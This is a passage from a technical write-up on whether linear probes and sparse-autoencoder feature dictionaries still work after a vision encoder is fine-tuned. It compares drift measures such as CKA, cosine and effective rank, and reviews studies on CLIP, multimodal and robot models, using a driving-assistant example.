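Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a rotation of exactly 90 degrees, but the old probe classifies these four frames correctly only up to about 63 degrees. CKA is 1 for every rotation, so it can't distinguish a harmless rotation of 10 degrees from a harmful one of 80.

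CKA can also fall when a probe still works. Suppose that, instead of rotating the activations, training makes the encoder six times as sensitive to wet roads, so that $(2, -1)$ becomes $(2, -6)$. The probe's scores don't depend on the second number, so they stay the same, but CKA falls to 0.35.

| Measure | No change | Rotated by 90° | Second number × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
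| Average cosine | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Average distance | 0 | 3.16 | 5 |
| Effective rank | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Frames the old probe gets right | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

For this probe, CKA, distance and effective rank all make the harmless change look worse than the harmful rotation. Only cosine is lower for the rotation, as it should be, but its value of 0.71 for the harmless change would still look alarming even though the probe works perfectly.

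A CKA of 1 doesn't show that a layer's representation is unchanged, although papers sometimes interpret it that way. In the rotation example, CKA is 1 even though every activation has changed. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which compares text-only models before and after fine-tuning, treats a value of 1 as meaning no change. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives a more cautious interpretation. It uses CKA to compare layers of multimodal models with a separate image encoder, and notes that a high score doesn't by itself show that a layer processes edges or textures.

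Embedding distance can do something that CKA can't, which is to guarantee a probe's answer on a particular frame. When an activation moves from $x$ to $y$, the probe's score changes by $w\cdot(y-x)$, and

$$|w\cdot(y-x)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert y-x\rVert$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the old score is 2. If the activation moved by 0.5, the new score is at least 1.5, so the probe must still report a red light. If it moved by 3, the answer may have changed. The guarantee requires the distance for each frame, not the average, and covers only the frames that the developers measured. It is also weaker for a Top-k dictionary, because when several scores are close, a small movement can change which latents are in the top $k$.

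Cosine similarity can be high even when a probe fails, because transformer activations often have a large component that is nearly the same for every input. Suppose each activation in the example had a third number that was always 100. After the same quarter turn of the first two numbers, every cosine would be $10000/10005$, or 0.9995, but the probe would still fail as before. Subtracting the original encoder's average activation from both sets removes the shared component, and the cosine drops back to 0.

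### Drift by layer and by task

*Continual Pretraining Prostate MRI ViT Encoder for Task Alignment* (Sidiqi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why one score for a whole encoder isn't enough. The encoder was pretrained to fill in missing parts of 5,524 three-dimensional prostate scans. The team fine-tuned it on separate medical tasks, without a language decoder, and compared four layers with their pretrained versions.

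| Fine-tuning task | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining lesions | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.340 | 0.767 |
| Scoring cancer risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

After training on lesions, three layers changed fairly little and the deepest one changed a great deal. The average CKA of 0.767 obscures this difference because it suggests a moderate change throughout the encoder. Someone using a dictionary at layer 7 would have less reason to worry than someone using one at layer 11.

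The same encoder hardly changed when it learned to score cancer risk. The two tasks used different datasets and different networks on top of the encoder, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference. Still, drift measured in one fine-tuning run can't be assumed to hold for another.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance* also found the largest changes in later layers, in all four of its text-only models. If multimodal training follows this pattern, it is a problem for interpretability tools, because researchers often build them near the end of the encoder, where the connector takes its input. A probe on an earlier layer might stay valid longer, but it would read activations that are processed further before they reach the decoder.

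### Joint training with several encoders

Ding and colleagues measured encoders from Eagle-X5, a model that joins five vision encoders to the seven-billion-parameter language decoder Vicuna. The encoders were trained jointly with the decoder. They are CLIP, SAM, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and Pix2Struct, the last of which learned from screenshots. For each image position, the model concatenates the encoders' vectors, and a shared connector maps the result into the decoder's input space.

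To find out what each encoder contributes, the team trained a separate model for each of the 31 possible combinations of the five encoders, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. They then measured each encoder's effective rank in its own part of the connector's input and averaged it across the models that included that encoder.

| Encoder | Alone | In pairs | In threes | In fours | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
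| CLIP | 54.8 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 54.0 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 63.6 | 27.5 |
| EVA-02 | 44.0 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 36.0 | 33.4 |
| Pix2Struct | 39.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| SAM | 17.5 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

CLIP used more directions when it trained alongside other encoders, while EVA-02, Pix2Struct and SAM used fewer. Ding and colleagues suggest that the encoders compete for space in the connector's output, which stays the same size however many encoders feed it.

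ConvNeXt's fall from 54.0 to 27.5 is less certain. The team trained each combination once, so each value comes from a single model. With four encoders, ConvNeXt's average rank was 63.6, higher than when it trained alone. Its rank also varied widely between models with the same number of encoders, with a standard deviation of 20.9 among the combinations of three. Another run with all five encoders could give a very different rank. The steady declines for SAM and EVA-02 are more convincing because they appear at every increase in the number of encoders.

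The table compares separately trained models, not one encoder before and after training, so it can't show that joint training raised CLIP's rank above that of the pretrained CLIP. It does suggest that how an encoder changes depends on what else is trained with it. A team that checked its CLIP tools on a one-encoder model should check them again after adding a second encoder and retraining.

An encoder can still be useful after its rank falls. In the five-encoder model, ConvNeXt's rank was about half what it had been alone, yet training without ConvNeXt lowered the average benchmark score by 2.44 points, more than leaving out any other encoder. Training without CLIP, whose rank had risen, lowered it by only 0.59 points. A probe may also keep working after the rank falls, since the direction it reads can survive while others shrink.

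Ding and colleagues also used CKA to measure directly how much each encoder's activations in the five-encoder model had changed since the pretraining checkpoint, separately for each test question. They then compared this drift between 17,470 questions that the model answered correctly and 8,202 that it got wrong. The table gives the gap between the two groups as Cohen's $d$, the difference in average drift divided by the typical spread within a group.

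| Encoder | Cohen's $d$ | Which questions had more drift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.165 | those answered wrongly |
| EVA-02 | −0.131 | those answered wrongly |
| ConvNeXt | +0.026 | almost no difference |
| SAM | +0.121 | those answered correctly |
| Pix2Struct | +0.170 | those answered correctly |

These effects are weak. If drift follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong answers, CLIP's value means that a randomly chosen correct answer has less drift than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The p-values are below 0.001 for every encoder except ConvNeXt, mostly because the number of questions is large.

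The opposite signs make it hard to treat drift as simply good or bad. Ding and colleagues interpret them to mean that CLIP and EVA-02 help most when they stay close to what they learned in pretraining, while Pix2Struct and SAM help by adapting to documents and object boundaries. The mix of questions could also produce this pattern. If Pix2Struct's activations change most on documents, and the model happens to answer document questions well, drift will correlate with correct answers even if it didn't help. Comparing questions of the same type would test this.

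In a separate check, the team fed one encoder a blank input, measured how far its activations moved, and looked at whether the model's answer changed. Across 80 combinations of encoder, question type and model variant, the strongest correlation between distance and answer change was 0.105, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from distance.

In the study, the CKA between CLIP's and ConvNeXt's activations on general visual questions was 0.848. The two are separate networks with different architectures, and nothing makes their activation dimensions correspond, so nobody would expect a CLIP probe to work on ConvNeXt. A CKA of 0.85 between an updated CLIP and the original is therefore no reason, by itself, to think the old probe works.

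The choice of images also affects these comparisons. CKA between CLIP and SAM was 0.815 on vision-centric questions and 0.655 on text and charts. A developer who measured drift only on street scenes could miss a larger change in how the encoder handles road signs.

### Drift during robot training

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually make one by training an existing vision-language model further on robot data, so drift can build up over several rounds of training.

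Shi and colleagues tracked two of these models, OpenVLA and π0.5, which is based on PaliGemma. They compared three checkpoints of each: the original vision-language model, the model after general robot training, and the model after fine-tuning on simulated household tasks. At every layer they averaged the activations over image positions, text positions, and both together, then calculated CKA between matching layers of two checkpoints.

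In π0.5, activations changed much more at text positions than at image positions. In OpenVLA, text activations stayed relatively stable, while image activations and the combined average changed more. So a team can't assume that robot training mainly affects how a model handles images, or mainly how it handles language.

Shi and colleagues took these measurements inside the decoder, where a change at an image position can come from the encoder, the connector or the decoder's own layers. The OpenVLA result therefore doesn't show that its encoder changed. Their drift scores are also averages over all layers, which can hide a large change in one layer, as happened in the prostate encoder. They note that they didn't run a baseline with random or shuffled activations and that CKA depends on the dataset and the averaging method, so they draw conclusions from differences between scores rather than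 individual scores.

They did give every checkpoint the same neutral description of the image, in place of the prompts that make the models act. If the prompt had changed between checkpoints, the activations would have differed even with identical weights. Anyone measuring drift in a decoder needs the same precaution, but it isn't necessary for an encoder that receives only the image.

Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA, layer by layer, with OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned to output continuous movements instead of choosing from a fixed list. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 of the 32-layer decoder, and the main changes were in the final third. They also compared four OFT models trained on different sets of tasks, using 30 images per comparison. The similarities between these models were 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 and 0.973 to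 0.992 at layer 31. The type of output therefore changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did.

Such high cosines in the early layers suggest that the decoder received similar inputs in both models, and therefore that their encoders and connectors had not diverged much. This inference assumes that the activations don't have a large shared component, which could keep the cosine above 0.999 even if the rest of the activation rotated by 90 degrees.

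Chen and colleagues probed PaliGemma, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl and found that joint training with a language decoder changes some encoders more than others.

The driving assistant's developers can find where their model changed by saving activations at the encoder's output, the connector's output and the image positions in a few decoder layers. If the encoder's output is identical at both checkpoints, any drift further along comes from the connector or decoder. If the encoder's output has moved, the developers should run the old tools first on the frames whose outputs moved furthest.

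## Testing an old probe on the changed encoder

Drift measurements show the driving assistant's developers which frames' representations changed most when they fine-tuned the encoder. To find out whether the red-light probe still works, they have to run it on the changed encoder. They compare three scores on the same held-out frames: the old probe on the original encoder, the old probe on the changed encoder, and a probe refitted to the changed encoder.

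### Running the test

The old probe must stay unchanged, including its bias, its threshold and any standardisation. Many probes standardise each number in the activation by subtracting its average over the fitting data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the developers recalculate those values on the changed encoder, they accidentally correct part of the drift, and the old probe looks better than it is.

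They should fit the new probe with the same labelled frames and settings as the old one. Otherwise, a gap between the two could come from the fitting rather than from the change to the encoder. Neighbouring frames from one drive look almost identical, so all frames from a drive should go in the same set, either fitting or test. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* likewise keeps both versions of an altered picture on the same side of the split.

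The old probe also needs to have worked on the original encoder. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies probes fitted on a language model to fine-tuned versions of it, but only after checking that the probes generalise on the original model.

A convenient score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a red light scores higher than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5. All the numbers in this table are invented:

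| Old probe, original encoder | Old probe, changed encoder | Refitted probe, changed encoder | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | the old probe is still valid |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.94 | the encoder kept the information but encodes it differently |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 | a linear probe can no longer read the information at this layer |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | the old probe works, but misses some of what is there |

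When both probes do badly on the changed encoder, the information may still be there. A more flexible probe, or one placed further downstream, might find it, or the refitted probe may have had too few examples. The developers should check these possibilities before concluding that training erased the information.

For the last row, it helps to know how much the old probe misses. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calculates the share of the available separation that an old probe keeps:

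$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old}})}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{refitted}})}$$

Here both AUCs come from the changed model, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with equal variance, $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$ is proportional to the distance between their means. For AUCs of 0.85 and 0.95, the share is $1.04/1.64$, or 63%. AUC compresses differences near 1, so a drop of 0.10 can mean a loss of more than a third of that distance.

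Detecting small differences in accuracy requires a large test set. With 1,000 independent frames, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 1,000 frames from a handful of drives are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Suppose training adds the same vector $c$ to every activation. The old probe's score for each frame becomes

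$$w\cdot(x+c)+b = (w\cdot x+b) + w\cdot c$$

so every score moves by the same amount, $w\cdot c$. The order of the frames stays the same, and so does the AUC. The threshold, however, is now in the wrong place. In this invented example the shift is −1.2 and the probe reports a red light above zero:

| Frames | Scores before | Scores after | Reported as red, before | Reported as red, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
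| four with a red light | 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 2.0 | −0.7, −0.3, 0.2, 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| four without | −2.1, −1.5, −0.9, −0.4 | −3.3, −2.7, −2.1, −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The AUC is 1 both before and after fine-tuning, but the alert now misses half the red lights. A shift in the other direction would cause false alarms instead. CKA can't detect either kind of shift.

This fault is easy to repair. The developers can run the same unlabelled frames through both encoders, average each encoder's activations, and move the threshold by $w\cdot(\bar y-\bar x)$. The repair fails if activations for frames with red lights shifted by a different amount from the rest, so the developers still need labelled frames to check it. They should report the AUC and the accuracy at the old threshold separately, since alerts depend on that accuracy.

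### An old probe that survived

Tsatsos ran the full comparison on text-only language models. He fitted a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to a version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Some harmless test prompts also contained alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), so a probe that only detected such words would do badly.

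| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | Refitted probe, successor | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.931 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.923 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 95% |

(The shares are averages over eight test splits, so they differ a little from what the average AUCs would give.)

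The old probes kept working even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. If the turn had been the only cause of lost separation, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of their separation, which is the cosine of the angle. They kept more than that in all four model families, probably because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so couldn't affect the score. Across these models and the developers' own chat versions, the size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUC.

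On a second set of prompts, the AUC changed by at most 0.042 between base model and successor, but the default threshold held up less well. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the successors, a difference that anyone using the probe as a filter would have noticed.

This is encouraging for reusing old probes, but the study covers one property, four model families (three built on Qwen2.5 and one on Llama 3.1) and 450 fitting prompts. It also covers language models processing text, whereas a vision encoder under joint training receives gradients through a connector and a decoder, and could drift in other ways.

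### Why familiar and unfamiliar images drift differently

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a model simple enough to show where drift comes from. The encoder is a single matrix $B$, which turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$. A head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v\cdot Bx$. Training minimises the squared error over examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$:

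$$L = \sum_i r_i^2, \qquad r_i = v\cdot Bx_i - y_i$$

The gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\,x_i^\top$$

Every term ends in a training input $x_i^\top$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the features of any input $x$ by

$$\Delta B\,x = -2\eta\Big(\sum_i r_i\,(x_i\cdot x)\Big)v$$

The product $x_i\cdot x$ measures how much the input $x$ overlaps with the training example $x_i$. If $x$ is at right angles to every training example, all the products are zero and its features stay the same at every training step. Training does change the features of inputs that overlap with the training data.

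As an invented example, suppose there is a single training frame $x_1 = (1,0)$, with an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The features of an input $x$ then change by $0.2\,(x_1\cdot x)\,v$. They change by $0.2v$ for a frame identical to the training frame, by $0.12v$ for a partly similar frame at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and not at all for a frame at $(0,1)$.

For an old probe with weights $w$, only the part of this movement along $w$ affects the score, so the score changes in proportion to $w\cdot v$. In this model, a training step harms the probe only if the head uses a direction that the probe also uses.

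If the driving assistant's developers fine-tune the encoder on daytime frames, the old probe should therefore lose more accuracy on daytime frames than on night frames. A probe refitted only on daytime frames learns the changed features and may fail at night, where the features are still close to the old ones. The developers need both kinds of frame in the fitting and test sets, and a separate score for each kind. Otherwise they could mistake a badly chosen fitting set for lost information.

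Kumar and colleagues prove a related result about the model's own head. Under mild conditions, a model whose head starts random or at zero makes errors on unfamiliar inputs throughout fine-tuning, even when the pretrained features are perfect. This happens because fine-tuning changes the features for familiar inputs but not for others, and the head adapts to the changed features. In their experiments with image classifiers, fine-tuning the whole model gave an average accuracy of 85.1% on familiar data and 59.3% on ten unfamiliar datasets. Training a new head on a frozen encoder gave 82.9% and 66.2%.

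Real networks follow the prediction only loosely. The team fine-tuned a network to recognise 17 kinds of animal, including some varieties, such as black bears, in the training set and leaving out others, such as polar bears. Image features moved by 0.0188 on average for the varieties in the training set and by 0.0167 for those left out. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

In each layer of a deep network, plain gradient descent leaves the weight matrix's output unchanged for inputs at right angles to all the training inputs that layer receives. But after a few layers most photographs share edges, textures and shapes, so hardly any image meets that condition. Changes in early layers also alter what later layers receive, and changes to bias terms shift a layer's output equally for every input. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each weight's update separately,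 which can spread changes into directions that the training inputs don't span, and weight decay shrinks the weights in all directions. Kumar and colleagues list non-linear activations, different learning rates for different layers and explicit regularisation as open questions.

### CLIP's text classifier as an old probe

CLIP comes with a ready-made set of probes. To classify an image without any fitting, a script passes phrases such as "a photo of a dog" through the text encoder and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. *Towards Fine-Grained Adaptation of CLIP via a Self-Trained Alignment Score* (2025) writes this zero-shot rule as

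$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\,\cos(f, Z^y)$$

where $f$ is the image vector and $Z^y$ is the text vector for class $y$. Once the text vectors have length 1, this is a linear probe with weights $Z$ and no bias, since the length of $f$ affects all classes equally. If training changes only the image side, $Z$ stays fixed, and the zero-shot accuracy that remains is an old probe's score on a changed encoder.

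Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, used this to test whether drift predicts the loss. He fine-tuned CLIP as an image classifier, with no language decoder, on satellite images (EuroSAT) and on cat and dog breeds (Pets). For each dataset, he trained all the image-side weights in some runs and used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, in the others. He ran each combination of dataset and method at four learning rates with three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs of six epochs each.

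He then measured how much of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy each run retained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. He calculated each run's CKA with the original CLIP on about 200 unlabelled images from the fine-tuning task and averaged it over all 12 layers. He calculated embedding drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new output vectors.

Across the 48 runs, CKA had a Spearman correlation of 0.960 with retained accuracy, where 1 means both rank the runs in the same order. The correlation for embedding drift was −0.919, but there isn't enough evidence to establish that either measure is better. CKA measured after the first epoch had a correlation of 0.959, about the same as at the end of training. This may depend on the training schedule, because the typical run made 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch.

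After settling the analysis, Xia added 48 runs on two further datasets, textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The correlations were 0.952 for CKA and −0.945 for embedding drift. He also measured retention on pictures of dishes (Food-101) and on drawings and other renditions of objects (ImageNet-R). The table gives the runs at the learning rate with the best validation accuracy:

| Task and method | Accuracy on the task | CKA | CIFAR-100 retained | Food-101 retained | ImageNet-R retained |
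|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, all weights | 97.2% | 0.802 | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | 95.2% | 0.900 | 86.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Pets, all weights | 88.3% | 0.676 | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| Pets, LoRA | 89.9% | 0.935 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| DTD, all weights | 71.8% | 0.743 | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| DTD, LoRA | 71.2% | 0.945 | 85.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB, all weights | 94.6% | 0.711 | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
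| GTSRB, LoRA | 80.8% | 0.876 | 67.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

Training all the weights on traffic signs did the most damage. CLIP retained only 7.0% of its original 61.33% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which leaves it about 4% accurate. CIFAR-100 photographs look nothing like close-ups of traffic signs, so the linear model, taken literally, predicts that their features would stay largely unchanged and the old classifier would still work. It therefore badly underestimates the damage here.

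The same fine-tuning can also damage some old probes much more than others. After all its weights were trained on EuroSAT, CLIP kept 83.6% of its accuracy on dishes and 41.2% on CIFAR-100. A good result for the red-light probe would therefore be weak evidence that a pedestrian probe still works.

The strong correlations don't establish a safe level of CKA. The Pets run with all weights fine-tuned had a lower CKA than the GTSRB one, at 0.676 against 0.711, but retained three times as much on CIFAR-100. The correlations were strong partly because the runs differed so much, from nearly untouched encoders to ruined ones. Among runs with the same dataset and method, the average correlation was 0.787. When Xia used CKA to choose among EuroSAT runs of similar task accuracy, the chosen run retained 50.1%, compared with an average of 41.2% for a random choice.

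CKA can't detect pure rotations, so its success here suggests that these training runs rarely rotated the activations without also changing which images had similar activations. The evidence covers small CLIP models, short training and classification tasks, and joint training with a decoder might give different results. Xia didn't refit the classifiers, so accuracy may have dropped even though the encoder kept the information in another form.

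CLIP's original text classifier can still work after the image encoder is retrained. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) retrained the encoder with an alignment method, and average zero-shot accuracy with the old classifier rose by 0.82 to 1.28 percentage points across three model sizes.

These accuracies come from picking the most similar phrase, which needs no threshold, so they can't show whether a threshold still works after fine-tuning. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports that the original CLIP's probabilities match its accuracy well, and attributes this to the alignment between images and text learned in pretraining. Developers whose application acts only when CLIP gives a probability of at least 90% should check whether the probabilities still match accuracy after fine-tuning.

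### Encoders taken out of multimodal models

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed probing of an encoder trained jointly with a language decoder, in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They connected SigLIP 2 to Qwen2.5 decoders, trained the connector and then the whole system, and finally trained the system on 20,000 more examples using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to reproduce a good answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the paper counts as reinforcement learning, trained it to prefer the good answer to a rejected one. Both methods updated every weight.

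The team then detached the encoder and connector and trained new linear probes on their output to recognise ImageNet categories. With a 1.5-billion-parameter decoder and the "large" SigLIP 2, accuracy was 48.53% after SFT and 50.51% after DPO. New two-layer probes that labelled each patch with the object it showed scored 30.18% after SFT and 30.89% after DPO. Decoder size mattered more than the choice between SFT and DPO. After DPO, an encoder trained with a seven-billion-parameter decoder scored 4.4 percentage points higher on ImageNet than one trained with a half-billion-parameter decoder.

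Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that favours the better answers within a group of attempts. New ImageNet probes scored 52.01% after SFT and 53.94% after GRPO.

These probes were all refitted, so the results suggest that the choice of post-training method affects how much information a linear probe can recover, but they don't show whether an old probe still works. A red-light probe fitted on the original SigLIP 2 could fail on both encoders or work on both. The gains are also differences between two post-trained encoders, so finding out whether joint training added or removed information requires fitting the same kind of probe on the original encoder. ImageNet scores from other papers can't replace that test, because their probes may use different layers or average the patches differently.

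Another experiment in the paper does include the original encoder. The team froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to read it, which amounts to a very large refitted probe. The average over 16 benchmarks was 52.4 with the original SigLIP 2, 54.6 after joint training with SFT and 55.6 with DPO. However, the team also reused one layer of the connector trained with each changed encoder. In an ablation, the reported average without that layer was 52.4, the same as the original's. Much of the gain may therefore come from the reused layer rather than from a more informative encoder.

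Other studies that probe encoders from multimodal models also refit their probes. Chen and colleagues did so for object recognition in PaliGemma, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* fitted a separate probe to each of six models' encoders to detect altered pictures. It also fitted one to an original CLIP as an outside reference, but none of the six models uses that exact CLIP, so this didn't test an old probe on a changed version of its own encoder.

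*FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, trains new probes on the frozen encoders of vision models and multimodal models. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) does the same to detect attempts to fool face recognition, and includes encoders from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. Both measure which encoder is the best starting point for a new classifier, not whether existing tools still work after an encoder is fine-tuned.

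None of these studies tested an old probe on an encoder after joint training with a language decoder. There is evidence from text models that old probes can still work after fine-tuning, and from CLIP trained as a classifier that they can fail badly. The driving assistant's developers can't tell from this evidence which outcome to expect.

The team already has both encoders, the old probe and labelled frames, so it can run the test itself with little effort. If its encoder started as CLIP or SigLIP, the team can also score both versions on a few dozen classifiers derived from phrases such as "a photo of a wet road". This requires the original model's final layers, which turn patch vectors into a single image vector. Joint training may never have updated those layers, because the decoder takes the patch vectors directly as input. If they weren't updated, a drop in accuracy would show that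 the patch vectors no longer suit those layers, which is a good reason to test every other old tool at that point in the encoder.

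## Testing an old feature dictionary on the changed encoder

Besides the red-light probe, the driving assistant's developers have a dictionary of thousands of labelled latents, fitted to the original encoder. One score isn't enough to test it on the fine-tuned encoder, because it may fail in different ways. It may reconstruct the new activations badly, or reconstruct them well but with different latents than before. It may also miss only a small part of each activation that the decoder needs.

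Morelli et al. and Lim et al. each tested an old feature dictionary on an adapted version of CLIP. The dictionary failed after ordinary fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights, but mostly kept working when the weights stayed frozen and training only added a few input vectors. Neither team trained the encoder jointly with a language decoder.

### Reconstruction error

The developers can start with FVU. They run held-out frames through the changed encoder, pass each activation $y_i$ through the old dictionary to get a reconstruction $\hat y_i$, and calculate

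$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the changed encoder's activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. Predicting the average activation for every frame scores 1. The same calculation on the original encoder gives the baseline.

As with the old probe, all the dictionary's stored values must stay unchanged, including any mean it subtracts. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, subtracts the mean activation and scales each activation to length 1 before training the dictionary.

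FVU can rise even if the reconstructions are as close as before. If the average squared error stays at 0.2 while the variance of the activations falls from 1 to 0.5, FVU doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Reporting the error and the variance separately shows which of them changed.

A single direction can also make FVU look good. If 90% of the variance lies along one direction and the dictionary reconstructs only that direction, FVU is just 0.10. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports FVU with the largest direction excluded.

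The same paper shows that such a direction can badly distort a comparison between checkpoints. When joint dictionaries were trained on two checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1.4B, only 2.7% of the 50 most important features appeared again after training from a different random seed. This share rose to 93.0% when the largest direction bypassed the dictionary, while bypassing a random direction made no improvement.

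### Feature overlap and latents that never fire

A low FVU doesn't show that the same latents are doing the work. Feature overlap compares the latents active on each frame before and after training. If $A_i$ is the set of latents active on frame $i$ with the original encoder and $B_i$ is the set with the changed one,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{|A_i|}$$

For example, suppose a dictionary has four active latents per frame. For a frame showing a junction, these are "red traffic light", "wet road", "kerb" and "lorry" before fine-tuning, and "red traffic light", "wet road", "brake light" and "road sign" after. Two of the four are the same, so the overlap for that frame is 2/4, or 0.5.

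The same dictionary has to run on both encoders. Training a second dictionary on the changed encoder and looking for matching latents would not show whether a difference came from fine-tuning the encoder or from training a new dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two dictionaries can differ even when their training data are identical.

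Overlap can fall without much damage to the reconstruction. In a Top-k dictionary, a small shift in the encoder's activations can swap the latents ranked 16th and 17th. One of Morelli and colleagues' runs, which penalised drift during training, had an FVU of 0.23, almost the same as the original encoder's, but an overlap of only 0.67. Overlap also counts strong and barely active latents equally, so the developers should separately check the latents their alerts use.

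Some overlap occurs by chance. If 16 of 2,048 latents are active on each image and all are equally common, two unrelated images share less than 1% of their active latents on average. In practice, some latents are more common than others, and three that fired on every image would alone produce an overlap of 19%. Comparing each frame's original latents with a different frame's new latents gives the chance level for a particular dictionary.

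The next check is the share of latents that never fire. Many dictionaries have a few of these even on their own encoder, so the useful number is how many latents fired before fine-tuning but not after. The test set has to be large, because a latent that fires on one frame in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not firing in 10,000 random frames even if nothing has changed. Counting only latents that fired at least ten times on the original encoder avoids most of these false positives.

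In a Top-k dictionary, the total number of activations is fixed, so when some latents stop firing, others must fire more often. A "lorry" latent that fired on 2% of frames before fine-tuning and fires on 60% afterwards has a problem, but counting the latents that stopped firing would not detect it.

### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

None of these checks shows whether the dictionary captures what the rest of the model uses. To test this, the developers replace the changed encoder's activations with the old dictionary's reconstructions, run the connector and decoder as usual, and measure how much worse the answers become.

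In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) describes a key evaluation metric for language models: how much the model's prediction loss rises when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. A short extra round of dictionary training cut that rise by 20% to 50%, so part of the rise comes from how the dictionary was trained. Developers therefore need the same measurement on the original encoder to know how much the encoder's change has added.

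Lim and colleagues ran the test on an unmodified CLIP. With the original activations, it classified 68.25% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With reconstructions it got 64.82%, and with every latent set to zero it got 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 categories. The share of useful accuracy that survived is

$$\frac{64.82-0.1}{68.25-0.1} = 95\%$$

The subtraction matters more for a multimodal model, because its decoder can answer many questions without the image. Suppose such a model answers 80% of questions correctly with normal activations, 74% with reconstructions and 50% with an average vector in place of every activation. The reconstructions then keep 24 of the 30 percentage points that vision contributes, or 80%. Without the subtraction, the result would be $74/80$, or 92.5%.

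The result can be better or worse than expected from FVU. A dictionary might lose a lot of variance that the decoder doesn't use, or it might reconstruct 95% of the variance but lose the few numbers that distinguish red from amber. Scoring questions about traffic lights separately would reveal that loss.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports all of these checks for a dictionary of 32,768 latents shared by several language models. Small trained adapters map each model's activations into a common space. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.132 to 0.145 on the four source models and 0.106 on OLMo, a further model tested without retraining the dictionary. No latents were dead. These FVUs are comparable because the models share a common space. An encoder before and after fine-tuning has no such space, which is another reason to report error and variance separately.

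### Why a random dictionary is a necessary control

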